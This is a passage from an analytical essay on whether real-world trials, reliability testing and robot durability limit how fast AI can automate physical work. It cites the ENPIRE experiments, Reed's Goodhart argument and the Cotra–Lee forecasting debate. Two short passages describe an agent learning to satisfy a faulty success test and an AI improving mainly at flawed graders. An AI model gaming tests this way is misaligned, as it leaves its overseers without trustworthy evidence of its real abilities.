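With the longer test on one arm, instant research would save only about six of the 106 hours, while nine more arms would save 90. So AI can make learning a task so quick that nearly all the remaining time goes into proving that the robot does it reliably, and adding robots then saves far more time than making the AI smarter.

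Someone or something also has to judge those 3,000 attempts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on coding agents for robots and concludes that programs are becoming easy to write, but trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get. It cites a test of thirteen AI systems that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

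An unreliable judge makes a team run more trials. Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a team wants to tell a policy with a 95% success rate from one with 80%. The judge would report success rates of about 74% and 66%, and the team would need about seven times as many attempts to detect this smaller gap. ENPIRE's judging programs are probably more accurate than this, since each handles one task and people have checked it.

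The success test may also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a test that contradicted the instruction or required something not mentioned in it. More intelligent agents might notice such mistakes, but an agent that only tries to raise its score could learn to satisfy a faulty test.

### Operating robots directly

All these agents learn by writing programs or training policies. The reader who replied to Wiseman's essay thought that a very capable AI would not need to do either. The reader wrote that people can use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot well "after hours not years of practice", and that an AI no better at this than people would hardly amount to an intelligence explosion.

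This is probably the most serious objection to the argument from trials. People already fly drones, work cranes and perform some surgery remotely, so a good deal of physical work counts as remote work. An AI that could do any remote job would have to be good at predicting what happens next and at learning unfamiliar tools, and those skills should help it control a robot. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and it lacks only an AI that can control it. A company could also copy an AI's skill to every robot of the same type, whereas each human operator has to practise separately.

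Today's models are much too slow to control a robot live. Hu and colleagues had a coding agent try this on three barcode tasks, choosing each movement after observing the result of the last. The robot spent over 50 times as long waiting for the model as moving, and it never finished a task in the time allowed. When the same model wrote a complete program beforehand, which took about 30 seconds, the robot finished all three tasks.

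Models may become fast enough to make every small correction themselves, but an AI could also decide what to do and leave the quick reactions to a smaller policy. ENPIRE's policies choose an action 30 times a second, or about every 33 milliseconds. But somebody has to train the smaller policy. Opus 4.7 could direct the robot dog within minutes because the dog could already walk, and Ilie and colleagues point out that none of their tasks involved this lower level of control. Human operators usually have similar help from the robot's software. ANYmal's training suggests that this lower level needs very little physical practice for walking, though it may need more for hands.

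The reader's argument also holds up fairly well for touch. A person operating a robot through a camera and a simple gripper feels very little, so an AI with the same equipment should be able to do the same jobs. ENPIRE's agents partly made up for the lack of touch by monitoring how hard the gripper's motor was working to detect when an object was slipping. Brooks's objection still applies to jobs that human operators can't do through today's robots, such as finding a screw by feel.

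Learning on the job is harder to assess. The hours of practice an AI operator would need are themselves real-world trials. But if it needed 20 hours on each new type of robot, the company could do that practice once per type and then copy the skill to thousands of machines. What the operator learned on one job might also shorten the practice needed for the next. After ENPIRE's agents mastered the pin task, they wrote down which training methods had worked, and agents learning to fit a graphics processor into its socket used these notes to reach a high success rate.

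People can learn a new machine in hours partly because they have spent decades using their own bodies. Nobody knows whether an AI that has learned mostly from text, images and programs will have an equivalent to that experience. The beach ball task suggests that Opus 4.7 had no equivalent, since non-experts learned to nudge the ball home by hand in less than a day. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably learn the task with more time and better supporting software.

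Even an excellent operator would have to show that it was safe. A driving examiner lets a learner drive alone after watching for less than an hour, because long experience shows how people who pass usually drive afterwards. No such experience exists for a new kind of AI driver. One that learned to drive in an afternoon would still have to drive RAND's 275 million miles without a death, unless regulators accepted other strong evidence. Its copies would share its mistakes, as the three Waymo cars in the same construction closure did. No operator, however skilled, can show that a knee joint will last 10,000 hours without waiting for it to wear.

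AI that operates robots directly would save the most time where failures do so little harm that a company can measure how often they happen while the robots do paid work. In homes and on roads, it would remove much of the training but far less of the validation.

### Whether skill needs practice in the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI could acquire such general skill inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs companies have only descriptions of the work, not records of anyone doing it. Learning more from each example doesn't help without any examples. Reed thinks simulated practice doesn't help either, because the AI can't tell whether a better simulated score reflects a real improvement.

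As evidence, Reed cites a well-known programming test in which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that improved itself against such tests, with no contact with the outside world, might appear to become superintelligent while improving mainly at tests. Reed concludes that companies will have to use AI throughout the economy before it becomes good at most jobs.

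Reed writes about work in general and hardly mentions robots, but some of the robot experiments support this view. Two of ENPIRE's three agents learned Push-T in simulation and then failed with a real block. SimEX's programs also failed almost every time before their first repair, even when the "real" robot was only another simulator.

The same experiments also show that a little practice can help a lot. SimEX's programs improved sharply after a single attempt and one repair, and five attempts were enough for most of the real tasks. ANYmal learned to hike without practising on the real robot, although its simulator needed recordings of the motors. Simulated practice can evidently teach skills that work on a real robot when the simulator gets the important physics roughly right.

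Reed also argues that no simulator could fully capture what customers want, because this is partly unknown until they react to a product. The argument applies to some robots, because people may behave differently around a driverless car and nobody can record that behaviour before they meet one. It doesn't apply to the friction between a gripper and a plate, which doesn't depend on what people want.

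Both Reed and Wiseman's reader could be right, because an AI may need practice in the world but perhaps only hours of it. They disagree about how far skills learned elsewhere carry over to an unfamiliar machine. Researchers can test this by giving a capable model a robot it has never used and measuring how long it takes to do useful work. Project Fetch was an early test, in which Opus 4.7 did the programming in minutes but failed with the ball.

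### Forecasts that depend on trials

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. This would require machines that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair one another. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

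Lee bases his estimate partly on sidewalk delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where the company Starship used them to deliver lunch. The robots, boxes on wheels that travelled at 4 miles an hour, seemed to work so well that he predicted they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suggests some combination of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits.

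The Starship example is good evidence that robots can spread slowly even after they work, but it does little to show that trials cause the delay. Starship's robots needed no major breakthrough, at least in hardware, and a robot that works but earns little money will spread slowly no matter how quickly engineers can test it. Lee's comparison with Waymo is more relevant. He says that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard.

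Lee also expects that making robots durable will take a long time. A humanoid that can do the work still won't be worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the necessary human abilities to at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots. His forecast therefore assumes that much of the testing and redesign comes after the robot first works.

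Cotra thinks poor control holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do. She expects AI to learn from fewer examples, and to handle unfamiliar jobs by reading about them, doing them badly at first and improving through trial and error. She therefore assumes that robots need trials, but expects these to be short and to happen on the job while companies are already automating other parts of production. She would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would make his earlier if the price, number and ease of repair of humanoids improved faster than he expects.

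Manufacturing could make Cotra's ten-year forecast difficult to meet even if trials took no time. If output doubled every year from China's 2026 rate of about 80,000 humanoids a year, the total would take a little over ten years to reach 100 million. To meet the forecast, production would have to grow faster than that, or AI would have to manage with fewer humanoids and more specialized machines. Cotra also allows for a different route, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work to develop tiny machines based on biology, but that work would require its own trials.

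Lee and Cotra's disagreement about unwritten knowledge resembles Reed's argument. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, other people might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because too much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work by then, because automating it is so profitable. In that case the AI would have practised in the real world, but during ordinary production rather than in a separate research programme.

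Forethought estimates that an early doubling of the robot population would take about a year, starting after most of these problems have been solved. The estimate assumes today's physical technology, but also plentiful AI labour that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. In one calculation, Forethought supposes that a humanoid costs $100,000 to build and does $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for another humanoid in about five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years to allow for building new factories quickly, then shortens it again because AI would replace expensive human planning and design.

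Forethought's other calculation starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, it could double them in about two years, and Forethought thinks better management by AI could at least halve that time. The appendix ends with a looser estimate of a few years. Neither calculation includes time for proving that a new robot is reliable or safe.

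Both also depend on how long the robots last. The $240,000 figure is based on a robot working day and night. A robot that made one copy of itself a year but wore out after 14 months would make barely more than one copy in its lifetime, so the population would grow slowly unless worn parts were cheap to replace.

Forethought's first stage avoids this problem because it needs no new robots. AI systems would direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Forethought estimates that this, along with better-run firms and more people doing manual work, could raise physical output about tenfold. Lee also thinks that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, if people accepted it.

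Wear tests would matter more as growth accelerated. If the number of robots doubled every month, which is slower than Forethought thinks is eventually possible, it would grow about 16,000-fold during a 14-month wear test. By the time a fault that takes 14 months to appear showed up, it would be in nearly every robot built to that design, and almost all of those robots would be less than a year old.
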